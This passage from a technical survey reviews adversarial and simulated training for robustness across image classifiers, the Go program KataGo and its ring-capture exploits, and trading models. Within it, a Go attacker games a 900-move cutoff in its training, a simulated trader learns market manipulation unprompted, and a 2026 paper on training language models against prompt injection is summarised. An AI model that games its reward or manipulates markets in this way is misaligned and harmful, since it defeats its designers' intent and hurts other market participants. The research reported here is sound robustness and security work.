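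These forecasting models also have to wait for data after a break. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that their forecasts depend on how much relevant history is available at the time. On the first morning of a lockdown there is none. Training on many simulated breaks might still shorten the wait, if it taught a network to distinguish a lasting fall in demand from a public holiday after two days instead of a week.

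## Image and text classifiers tested on new places and later years

The electricity forecasters adapted after a change, but classifiers, which sort images or text into categories, often cannot because the right answers arrive too late. A hospital may take months to find out that its classifier misread a tissue slide. Researchers have tried to make classifiers robust in advance, and several of the best-known methods use an adversary.

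### Training on the worst small change

For the small colour photographs in a standard collection called CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues let the opponent change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. For every training image, the inner step starts at a random point within that limit and repeats this update seven times:

x ← Π( x + 2 · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which changing each colour value increases the loss, and Π brings any value more than 8 from the original back to that limit. Each parameter update needs these seven extra gradient calculations first, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

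An opponent can change a classifier's output a lot by making tiny changes to many inputs at once. Suppose a classifier scales an image's 3,072 colour values to between 0 and 1, multiplies each by 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. If every value moves by 0.03 in the most harmful direction, the total moves by 0.92. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.02. Camera noise resembles the random case, so worst-case training guards against changes that rarely occur in ordinary photographs.

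Worst-case training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR10, the network got 95.2 per cent right after normal training and 87.3 per cent after worst-case training, so its errors more than doubled. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.2 to 98.8 per cent, but it dropped sharply once the changes to the images went slightly beyond the limit used in training. Training against a weaker attack that takes only one large step gave no protection from the multi-step attack. Small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave the same answer for every image.

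A new camera or hospital changes images in ways that adversarial training does not simulate. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) warn in *WILDS* that robustness to artificial changes need not carry over to real ones, and cite a method that improved results on standard photographs but consistently worsened them on satellite images. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Artificial changes can help when they match the real ones. For example, training on artificially blurred images improves accuracy on naturally blurry photographs.

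Worst-case training may still produce a better starting point for new tasks. Hadi Salman and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks trained this way on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, often did better than conventionally trained ones after further training on a different task. That benefit requires labelled examples of the new task.

### Hiding where a case came from

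A domain-adversarial network uses unlabelled examples from the new place instead, and learns features that make it hard for its critic to identify which source an image came from. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) did this by reversing the critic's gradient.

Neural networks learn by sending a gradient backwards from each error, which shows how every parameter should change to reduce it. Ganin and colleagues put an extra layer between the features and the critic. It passes the features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient on its way back. The critic therefore gets better at identifying the source, while the same training step makes the features less useful for doing so:

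θ_f ← θ_f − μ ( ∂L_label/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_source/∂θ_f )

Here θ_f are the parameters that produce the features, μ is the step size and λ is the weight on hiding the source. If the inner minus sign were a plus, training would make the features reveal the source. The researchers raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because the signal from an untrained critic is mostly noise.

The method worked well on several pairs of image collections:

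| Labelled training images | Images to classify | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | Trained on labelled images of the new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | The same kind of digits over photographic backgrounds | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Computer-generated numbers | Photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Photographed house numbers | Handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
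| Computer-generated traffic signs | Photographed traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Photographed house numbers | about 25% | no improvement | – |

The gains with computer-generated images support the case for simulation, although the researchers had varied the artificial numbers in ways chosen to resemble the real ones. The gain for text was tiny. The researchers trained classifiers to judge whether Amazon reviews of one type of product, such as books, were favourable, and then tested them on reviews of another type, such as kitchen appliances. Over twelve pairs of product types, the domain-adversarial network's accuracy averaged 76.3 per cent, compared with 76.1 per cent for the same network without a critic.

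Hiding the source can also do harm. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have a disease and a tenth of those at another do. If the features hide the hospital perfectly, the classifier must flag the same share of patients at both. If it flags half, at least 40 per cent of its answers at the second hospital are wrong, and if it flags a tenth, at least 40 per cent are wrong at the first. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the method has removed the divergence but raised the lowest possible sum of the two hospitals' error rates to at least 0.4. If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' theorem can correct for this kind of label shift without an adversary.

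### Inventing harder images

Adversarial data augmentation needs no examples from the new place. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start with images from a single source, train a network briefly, and then alter each image to make it harder:

maximise over x′: L(θ, x′, y) − (γ/2) ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

The function *g* gives the network's features for an image, and γ sets the penalty for changing them. Mądry and colleagues limited the change to each pixel, whereas this penalty allows large pixel changes, such as new colours, as long as the features stay similar. The computer adds the altered images to the training set with their original labels, resumes training, and repeats the process against the improved network. Four rounds turn 10,000 images into 50,000. Domain randomisation also produces varied images, but it requires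 a simulator and chooses its variations at random.

Volpi and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits, then added hard cases found by an adversarial search. This raised accuracy from 28.3 to at most 34.6 per cent on house numbers, and from 54.8 to at most 60.1 per cent on digits over photographic backgrounds. These are the best results from 44 combinations of settings, picked by their test scores, so they somewhat overstate the gains. On digits from postal codes, which look much like the training digits, no combination beat plain training. The researchers suggest that this is because the search moves the training set away from familiar digits.

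They also tested the method on images of simulated streets, scoring how closely the network's outlines of roads, cars and buildings matched the true ones. When the network was trained only on images of a motorway at night, the method raised its average score in two towns, across five kinds of weather, season and light, from 13.1 to 21.8 out of 100. When it was trained only on images of a city in spring, the method lowered its average score elsewhere from 20.2 to 17.9. The method usually helped, but an engineer without images from the new place cannot check in advance whether it will.

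### Plain training against the special methods

Researchers had usually tested each new method with their own choice of network, data and tuning. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare nine methods under the same conditions on seven image collections. Each collection contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out. They gave every method 20 random settings, repeated the study three times, and trained 45,900 networks in all.

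| Method | Average accuracy, settings chosen on the training domains | Average accuracy, settings chosen with answers from the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Domain-adversarial network | 66.4% | 68.2% |
| Extra weight on the domains with the worst error | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| Matching averages and correlations of features across domains (CORAL) | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| Matching whole distributions of features (MMD) | 66.8% | 69.4% |

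No method beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average. The domain-adversarial network was at a disadvantage here because it was trained without images from the test domain and could only hide the differences among the training domains. Volpi's method was not among the nine.

"Plain" training also included some artificial variation. Except on the digit collections, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly cropped and mirrored the training images, shifted their colours and turned a tenth of them grey. They describe this simple form of domain randomisation as removing features, since a network trained on randomly coloured images cannot rely on colour. If colour misleads the network in the new domain, accuracy there should improve. The results therefore count against adversarial methods but not against artificial variation in general.

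In the Colored MNIST collection, a digit's colour helps to predict its label in the training domains but misleads in the test domain. When the researchers chose settings using the training domains, every method scored about 52 per cent, little better than chance. When they chose settings using labels from the test domain, which an engineer facing a new domain would not have, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2 per cent, against 58.5 for plain training. This method looks for features that have the same relation to the label in every domain.

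Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS, a set of ten datasets, to test models in conditions closer to real use. The datasets include tissue slides from five hospitals, wildlife photographs from 323 cameras and satellite images from several continents. A tumour classifier trained by the standard method was about 93 per cent accurate on slides from the hospitals it had trained on and about 70 per cent accurate on slides from a new one. A land-use classifier tested on satellite images from later years was 55.3 per cent accurate in the Americas and 32.8 per cent accurate in Africa. Existing methods for resisting such shifts did not close these gaps, and all three that the researchers tried on the tumour slides did worse than standard training.

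The WILDS benchmark cannot show how often models trained on historical data fail, because Koh and colleagues included only shifts that caused a large drop in performance. They rejected several other candidates, including object recognition from cars in new locations and classification of Amazon reviews from later years, because models trained only on historical data did not show a large drop on them.

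The first version of WILDS, like DomainBed, gave the methods no unlabelled data from the new place. In 2021, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues added such data to eight of the ten collections and tested methods that use it, including domain-adversarial networks. They reported limited success.

To study changes over time, *Wild-Time* (2022) compared 13 approaches on six tasks in areas such as news, healthcare and facial recognition. Models trained on earlier years performed about 20 per cent worse on later ones, on average. No approach was consistently more robust than plain training. Some approaches updated the model as new periods arrived, so online adaptation does not always bring the gains it brought for electricity demand.

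### Whether the tests had too few training domains

Defenders of the special methods can reply that the tests provided too few training domains. Most of these methods look for features that stay reliable across domains, which requires many domains. Suppose a classifier trains on slides from three hospitals, and at each hospital 20 irrelevant traits, such as the shade of the stain, are linked to disease by chance, positively or negatively with equal odds. Each trait has a one in four chance of being linked in the same direction at all three hospitals, so about five of the 20 will look as reliable as a real sign of disease. With ten hospitals, the chance for each trait falls to one in 512, and probably none will.

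A theoretical result supports this reply. In 2020 Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, invariant risk minimisation can fail unless there are more training domains than misleading features. DomainBed's datasets most often have four domains, which leaves three for training when one is held out for testing.

A shortage of training domains, such as separate cameras, is a less convincing explanation for the results on WILDS, whose wildlife collection has 323 cameras. On new cameras, plain training scored about 31 out of 100 and CORAL, the best of the methods designed for new domains, scored about 33, with every species weighted equally. A collection with many domains can still have too little data, however. The WILDS collection of computer code comes from 8,421 repositories that average only 18 files each.

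Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that many popular benchmarks are poorly designed for testing whether a method ignores misleading features, because those features still help prediction in the test domain, so a method that discards them loses accuracy. On this view, plain training has done well partly because the shifts tested were mild, and a real regime change would be more like the shift in Colored MNIST than a change in drawing style.

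In principle, simulation could supply the missing domains. GIGAFLOW gave its simulated drivers thousands of different motives, and a program can generate any number of simulated hospitals. But the programmer has to know how hospitals differ, and many of the features that mislead classifiers are ones nobody had noticed.

### Broader data instead of an adversary

These benchmarks are now history in one important respect. Their networks mostly started from ImageNet or from nothing, while later developers start from models trained on hundreds of millions of images from the internet. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, which learned to match 400 million images with their captions. They compared it with an ordinary network, trained on ImageNet, that had exactly the same accuracy on ImageNet's own test photographs:

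| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Household objects at odd angles and in unusual rooms | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

These gains are many times larger than any in DomainBed, and CLIP achieved them without an adversary or a simulator. The amount of data, the captions or the training objective could explain them, among other things. Alex Fang and colleagues (2022) varied these factors one at a time and found that the diversity of the training images was the main cause, while the others contributed little or nothing. This agrees with the earlier survey by Taori and colleagues, in which larger and more varied training data was the main exception to the general failure.

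This result only partly supports the case for wild simulation. Models need a far wider range of conditions than any one organisation's records contain, but historical data can supply that range if it comes from enough places, as it did in the cyclone experiments.

CLIP may not be handling unfamiliar images at all, because its web training data may already include similar ones. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). They sorted a huge collection of web images by style and trained versions of CLIP only on natural photographs, so that sketches and paintings were new to them. Much of CLIP's advantage disappeared, and they concluded that training on web data creates an "illusion" of generalisation beyond the training range.

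Special methods have also returned in a new form, which trains a large pretrained model further on the training domains while trying to preserve what it has already learned. Ordinary further training on one dataset tends to make a model less robust on others. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the model's parameters from before and after this training largely prevents that loss. Their method improved accuracy on data that differed from the training data by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier work.

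In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025), Piotr Teterwak and colleagues asked whether good results on new kinds of images come from such methods or from the pretraining. They divided DomainBed's test images according to how well the pretrained model already matched each image to its correct label. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they tested struggled on the rest. The gap that these methods set out to close in 2020 therefore remained for images that pretraining had not already taught the model to recognise.

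Simulation is most useful for images that are scarce or don't exist yet. The internet has millions of sketches, but far fewer images of tissue slides prepared with an unusual stain, and none of a product that has not gone on sale. An engineer who knows what the product will look like can generate pictures of it, as Ganin and colleagues did with traffic signs.

Broad pretraining also makes it harder to test how well a model handles change over time. A model trained on web pages collected in 2024 may already have learned from the "later years" in a benchmark published in 2022, so a high score would not show that it can handle data newer than its training data. A fair test has to use headlines, photographs and medical records created after the developers last collected training data.

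## Go programs trained against opponents that look for weaknesses

Researchers often cannot tell whether a test condition was new to a model trained on web pages. The board game Go mostly avoids this problem. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules never change and a computer can apply them exactly, so a simulated game is a real game, with no sim-to-real gap and no regime change. If a Go program fails, it either had too little practice in positions like the ones where it lost or did not learn enough from that practice.

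KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program. It learns by self-play, and by 2022 its training had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor, here Nvidia's V100). Self-play is already a form of adversarial training, since each copy tries to beat the other. In idealised versions it provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The shortfall of a real program π is its exploitability:

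exploitability(π) = v* − min_φ u(π, φ)

Here u(π, φ) is the probability that π beats opponent φ, and the minimum is over every possible opponent. v* is the probability of winning when both sides play perfectly, which is 0.5 if they take each colour equally often. Nobody can search every possible Go opponent, so a trained attacker gives only a lower limit on exploitability. For example, an attacker that wins 97 per cent of its games shows that exploitability is at least 0.47. A failed attack doesn't show that π is hard to exploit, because a different attacker might still win.

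### An attacker that trained on one frozen opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker much as Wu had trained KataGo, except that the attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than copy it.

Both programs choose moves by tree search. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search then walks repeatedly down the tree of possible continuations. On its own turns it follows the move *c* with the highest value of

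V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimate for the positions explored so far beyond *c*, and p(c) is the probability the network gives to *c*. S and S(c) count the positions explored from the current point and from *c*, and α sets how much the search favours moves it has explored less. Each walk is called a visit, and the program plays better with more visits. But if the network rates a losing sequence of moves as both unlikely and harmless, the search seldom explores it.

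KataGo's search assumes that its opponent chooses moves the way it does. Wang and colleagues instead built an attacker whose search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The attacker began with random parameters and would have lost every game against the full program, so it first trained against an early version of KataGo from Wu's public archive. Whenever the attacker won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version or gave KataGo more search visits.

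The first successful attack took 20 GPU-days. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, under scoring rules it had trained with. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

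The researchers then trained an attacker against the patched program for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. This attacker had a different strategy and used 600 visits a move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

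The last two rows are for KataGo without the passing patch. The patch made little difference, since the attacker won 97.3 per cent of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 visits. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits it needs over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Fifty games is a small sample, so a 72 per cent score fits a true rate between about 58 and 84 per cent. Even so, more search clearly helps but does not solve the problem.

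The attacker loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

### The ring that KataGo misjudged

The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. It then closes in on the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could escape by capturing the small group in the middle first, which an amateur would do easily. Instead, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

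Wu, commenting on the online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, reported that editing the board to break the ring removes the misjudgement in many such positions, even when the other tactical features stay the same. He has suggested that the network learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. For example, the network might pass a count of free points from stone to stone and, in a ring, count the same points twice.

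Years of self-play did not correct this mistake. Both copies of KataGo overestimate how safe the ring is, so neither attacks the other's, and the games contain no captures of a ring to learn from. Millions of simulated games can therefore have the same kind of gap as a historical record.

Humans could also exploit the weakness, and other Go programs shared it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90 per cent of games, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used ring attacks to beat several more leading programs. The attacking program won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, but it had never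 trained against either.

### Practising the positions that lost

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it then won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

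Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested attackers against versions that had far more of this practice. The original attacker never beat the December 2023 network, but a retrained attacker won 65 per cent of games against it at 4,096 visits.

They also trained another attacker from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered rings, hoping it would find a different weakness. It found that KataGo would needlessly give away two stones, planning to take one back, even though a rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture. This "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is still superhuman, though it worked less well against deeper search.

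Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift attacker's from 91 per cent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older ring attacker for 293 GPU-days against the May network. The retrained attacker won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536, using a larger, oblong ring.

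The gift attacker's training also showed that a Go simulator can be imperfect even though the rules of Go are exact. To save computing time, the researchers had added a rule that stopped any game at 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The attacker learned to drag games out to that limit, and kept doing so until the researchers scored those games as worse than an ordinary defeat.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

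Wu patched KataGo whenever someone published an attack. Tseng and colleagues automated this cycle. They took the undefended KataGo of 2022 and trained it on 82 per cent self-play games and 18 per cent games against the original ring attacker. They then froze this defender and retrained the attacker until it won again or reached the training limit for the round. They repeated this nine times.

Each defender soon won more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained on, and it also beat the earlier attackers. The ninth defender lost about 3 per cent of games to the eighth attacker. But the ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59 per cent of games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

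That attacker had the advantage of following the defender through every round. The researchers also trained two attackers against only the finished defender. These attackers won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. They also made it weaker in ordinary games, where the 2022 version they had started from won 66 per cent of games against it.

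### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. If Wu's explanation is right, a vision transformer might not have the weakness, because it can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play and estimate that it reaches top human level at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

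The original attacker, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits, though a player this weak should win none. After retraining, the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. A stronger transformer might do better, since this one had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with the more than 20,000 that Tseng and colleagues estimate for the 2022 KataGo. They also cite a hybrid of the two designs that another team found more robust on a set of ring positions, though still vulnerable.

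KataGo has since moved to a transformer design. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the analysis service AI Sensei reports that the new design misreads complicated fights less often. The claim concerns ordinary playing strength, which had never protected KataGo from rings.

| Defence | Known attacker wins | Newly trained attacker wins | New attacker's computation, as a share of the defender's |
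|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| Same, gift attack | – | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Practice on attack positions, to May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 | 75% at 4,096 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | about 3% at 300 | 59% at 4,096 | 26% |
| Nine rounds, attacker that saw only the result | – | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

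The shares in the last column include the compute used to train any earlier attacker the new one started from. For the transformer, the retraining alone took less compute than training the defender.

### Repairing a failure and removing its cause

Adversarial training did what it promised against opponents it had met. The trouble lies in the difference between two objectives. Repeated rounds of attack and defence solve roughly

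maximise over θ: average over i of u(θ, φᵢ)

where φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the attackers found so far. General robustness requires

maximise over θ: min_φ u(θ, φ)

over every opponent that could exist. The two would agree if beating the listed attackers taught the network whatever it needed to beat the rest. For a person, it does. The ring attacks differ in the size of the ring and in the shape of the stones inside it, and someone who understands how to defend against one can defend against nearly all of them. KataGo's network learned each variety more or less separately.

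Tseng and colleagues use this contrast to propose a test, under which a program is not robust if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could take over at some point in a game the program lost and reliably save it. Every defended program they examined fails this test, because amateurs can see the right move against all of these attacks.

Worst-case training on images has a similar limit, but there the designer chooses which attacks are permitted. In Go, opponents can play in any legal way, and the attackers used in training covered a tiny part of those possibilities. This makes the result more discouraging for real applications, where the rules can also change.

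### Whether more attackers would be enough

The case for continuing adversarial training is that repairs take relatively little compute. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls defence against any fixed attack "quick and easy" and suggests that a working defence might be built on that. Across the nine rounds, the defenders used 282 GPU-days and the attackers 5,114, about 18 times as much. Training may also leave fewer weaknesses to exploit. The retrained attacker of December 2023 won with almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that few others still worked. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute.

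The difficulty is the amount of computation required. At an average of 568 GPU-days per attacker, finding 100 of them would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than the 41,500 that Tseng and colleagues estimate for KataGo's entire training up to May 2024. A failed attack is also hard to interpret. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that beat deep search, so the two attackers stuck at 4 and 5 per cent may or may not have been close to a breakthrough.

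Tseng and colleagues suggest using attacks that need less compute, such as disturbing the defender's internal calculations directly instead of learning to play whole games. They also suggest training against a population of opponents. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), for example, each new player learns to beat a mixture of all the earlier ones, which should expose it to strategies that a copy of itself would never try.

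*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a two-player fighting game, comparing PSRO and a similar method, league training, with a program that had learned without a second player. Almost all the programs trained with opponents were harder to exploit. Yet a newly trained exploiter learned to beat every one of them more than half the time, and human players could win fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks. This agrees with the results in Go, though the fighting game is much simpler.

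Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the usual tests are too lenient. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, card-playing agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, though each measurement comes from a single training run. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* tested six reinforcement learning defences against 432 differently configured attackers, and attacker settings that worked against one defence often failed against another. Tseng and colleagues trained only a few attackers against each Go program, so the attackers' win rates are more likely to understate the programs' remaining weakness than to exaggerate it.

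The most encouraging result for training against varied attackers comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trained models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker slips malicious instructions into the text a model receives. Models trained against attackers that kept learning resisted attacks held out from training better than models trained against fixed attackers. But the paper also describes attackers settling on a narrow class of strategies, much as the Go attackers kept returning to rings. Held-out attacks are also easier to resist than a new attacker trained against the finished model, and the Go defences failed against new attackers of that kind.

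In all the Go experiments, the attacker played against a program that did not change. A human player who loses to a ring once will look out for it in the next game, but KataGo keeps losing the same way until someone retrains it. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest letting the defender update while attackers are still learning how to beat it. This online adaptation would make attacks harder because an exploit might stop working before the attacker had perfected it. They did not test the idea, and an opponent could also deliberately teach bad habits to a defender that learns from its games.

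## Trading models trained on synthetic markets

A Go program can play as many new games under the same rules as its computing budget allows, but a trading model has only one market history to learn from. Twenty-five years of daily prices cover about 6,300 trading days, and most of the serious turmoil in that period occurred in a few episodes, such as the 2008 banking crisis and the 2020 pandemic crash. *Fake data can help backtesters up to a point* reports that investors who trade using statistical models often complain that they can test their ideas on only one version of history.

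Other traders also respond to what a model does. A pattern in past prices can vanish once enough people trade on it, which is the Lucas critique on a small scale. A large order moves the price against whoever placed it. Back-tests replay old prices, so they leave out both effects.

*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) trained a trader in an artificial market where orders moved prices. The training used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the most successful versions of a strategy. The trader arrived at market manipulation as its best strategy, although nobody had designed it to manipulate. It could not have learned this in a back-test, where historical prices don't respond to its orders. The study was a single small simulation, meant only to show that this can happen. It supports training in simulation, but it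 also shows that a realistic simulator can teach a model to break the law.

### How to build an artificial market

The simplest artificial markets are formulas. Geometric Brownian motion, which underlies the standard theory of option prices, changes the price by a random percentage at each step, and the typical size of the change stays constant. The Heston model of 1993 lets that size vary randomly too. These formulas have few parameters and run quickly, but they produce only the kinds of price movement their designers built in.

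Generative networks learn the movements from data. TimeGAN and Quant GANs, for example, adapt the GAN to series of prices, and later researchers have tried diffusion models, which refine random noise into a price series step by step. Researchers judge the output by "stylised facts", regularities that appear in most markets:

- Today's return says little about whether tomorrow's will be positive or negative.
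- Large movements cluster, so a turbulent day tends to follow another turbulent day.
- Volatility, the typical size of price movements, tends to rise after prices fall (the leverage effect).
- Extreme days are much more common than a bell curve implies.

A generator can match all of these and still leave out the market's response to the model's own orders. To include it, researchers fill a simulator with artificial traders whose orders set the price. *Adversarial trading* (2021) simulated a market with 40 investors and one market maker, a dealer that continually offers to buy and sell, then added a trader that placed small orders to mislead the market maker. The market maker's median profit fell further than when the extra trader placed orders at random. But the misleading trader lost about 50,000 on average, so it had no financial reason to attack. The investors' average loss fell from about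 4,000 to 2,000.

A synthetic market is only as realistic as its simulated traders. Lopez Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* replaces hand-written trading rules with language models, each given a role such as value investor or market maker. The models respond too slowly for the simulator to match orders as they arrive, so it settles all orders at the end of each round.

### An adversary that changes the economy

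*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* combines a fitted generator with an adversary. Its trading model trades nine exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like shares. Three follow American share indices, four follow commodities, one follows the yen, and one follows the pound. Once a day, the model bets that a fund will rise or fall, or stays out. Its reward is the change in the value of its account after fees.

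The generator takes recent market data, random noise and 46 American economic indicators, including interest rates, and produces the next stretch of returns, price ranges and trading volumes. The researchers first trained one network to compress market data and rebuild it, and another to predict the next compressed state from the current one. They then trained the generator as a standard GAN, with extra penalties to keep the averages and spreads of its output close to those of real data and to make it produce different markets from different noise.

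The adversary cannot set prices directly. It alters the economic indicators, and the generator turns the altered indicators into prices. The researchers justify this by pointing out that economic statistics appear slowly, so the true state of the economy on any trading day differs from the published figures. The training problem is

maximise over θ: min_φ E [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], with prices drawn from G(m + ε·u_φ, past prices, noise)

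Here θ and φ are the parameters of the trader and the adversary, *r* is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. G is the generator, *m* the published indicators, u_φ the adversary's change to them, and ε the weight that limits its size. The trader does not observe this change. A separate network uses recent market data to estimate a range of values for the market's hidden state. The trader uses this estimate much as the robot hand used its memory.

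Two networks that each learn to beat the other's latest strategy can end up cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always answers the opponent's last move goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If each player instead answers the average of the opponent's past moves, the averages settle at one-third for each move, which nobody can exploit. The trader and the adversary used this method, called fictitious self-play. Each kept a running average of its past strategies and trained against the other's average.

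### Results on nine funds

The researchers trained the generator and the trader on prices up to 2017, used 2018 to 2020 for validation, and tested on 2021 to 2024. The table shows their average results over the nine funds.

| Trading model | Yearly return | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the fund and hold it | −0.2% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 9.7% | 25.5% |
| Same, with hidden-state estimate and averaged self-play | 10.4% | 23.2% |
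| Adversary that disturbs the trader's inputs, no generator | 8.9% | 20.6% |
| Generator steered by random noise | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Generator and adversary, without averaged self-play | 9.1% | 25.2% |
| Full method | 16.5% | 17.8% |

This trading experiment directly compared a trained opponent with random variation, which the robot experiments never did. The adversary raised the annual return by 4.5 percentage points over random variation, with smaller losses along the way. Without averaged self-play, however, the generator and adversary together did worse than a trader that used no synthetic prices.

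The full method had the highest return on seven of the nine funds. The researchers report that its advantage is statistically significant, with a p-value against several rivals of 0.00195, the smallest that nine pairs can produce. That test treats the nine funds as independent, although the three share funds tend to move together and all nine cover the same years. The researchers also don't report how much results vary between training runs, giving only one figure for each method and fund. Over four years, luck typically shifts a strategy's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by variability, usually stated per year) by about 0.5. On the fund that tracks the S&P 500, the full method's Sharpe ratio was 1.20 and that of ordinary reinforcement learning was 0.84.

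The buy-and-hold baseline looks wrong. The paper gives a return of 7.7 per cent a year for holding the fund that tracks the S&P 500, but the index rose by more than half between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024, or about 14 per cent a year by the paper's formula. The test may have ended earlier than stated. Any error should matter less for comparisons between the trained models, since they presumably all used the same prices.

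The generator also reproduces the links between prices and economic indicators imprecisely, and the adversary acts only through those indicators. The researchers measured how far the correlations in the generator's output were from those in real data. For these links, the gap was 0.27, compared with 0.31 for the best of five earlier generators. That is a substantial error, since correlations run only from −1 to 1. The generator did much better on two of the stylised facts, with gaps of about 0.04 for the relation between successive returns and 0.05 for the clustering of large movements, about half those of the best rival.

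### Whether 2021 to 2024 was a new regime

The test years included a real economic change. American inflation reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 5 per cent in little over a year. The oldest of the nine funds dates from 1993, and inflation never passed 6 per cent between then and the end of the training data. If the adversary pushed inflation above that level, the generator had to extrapolate, because there was no record of how these funds responded to it.

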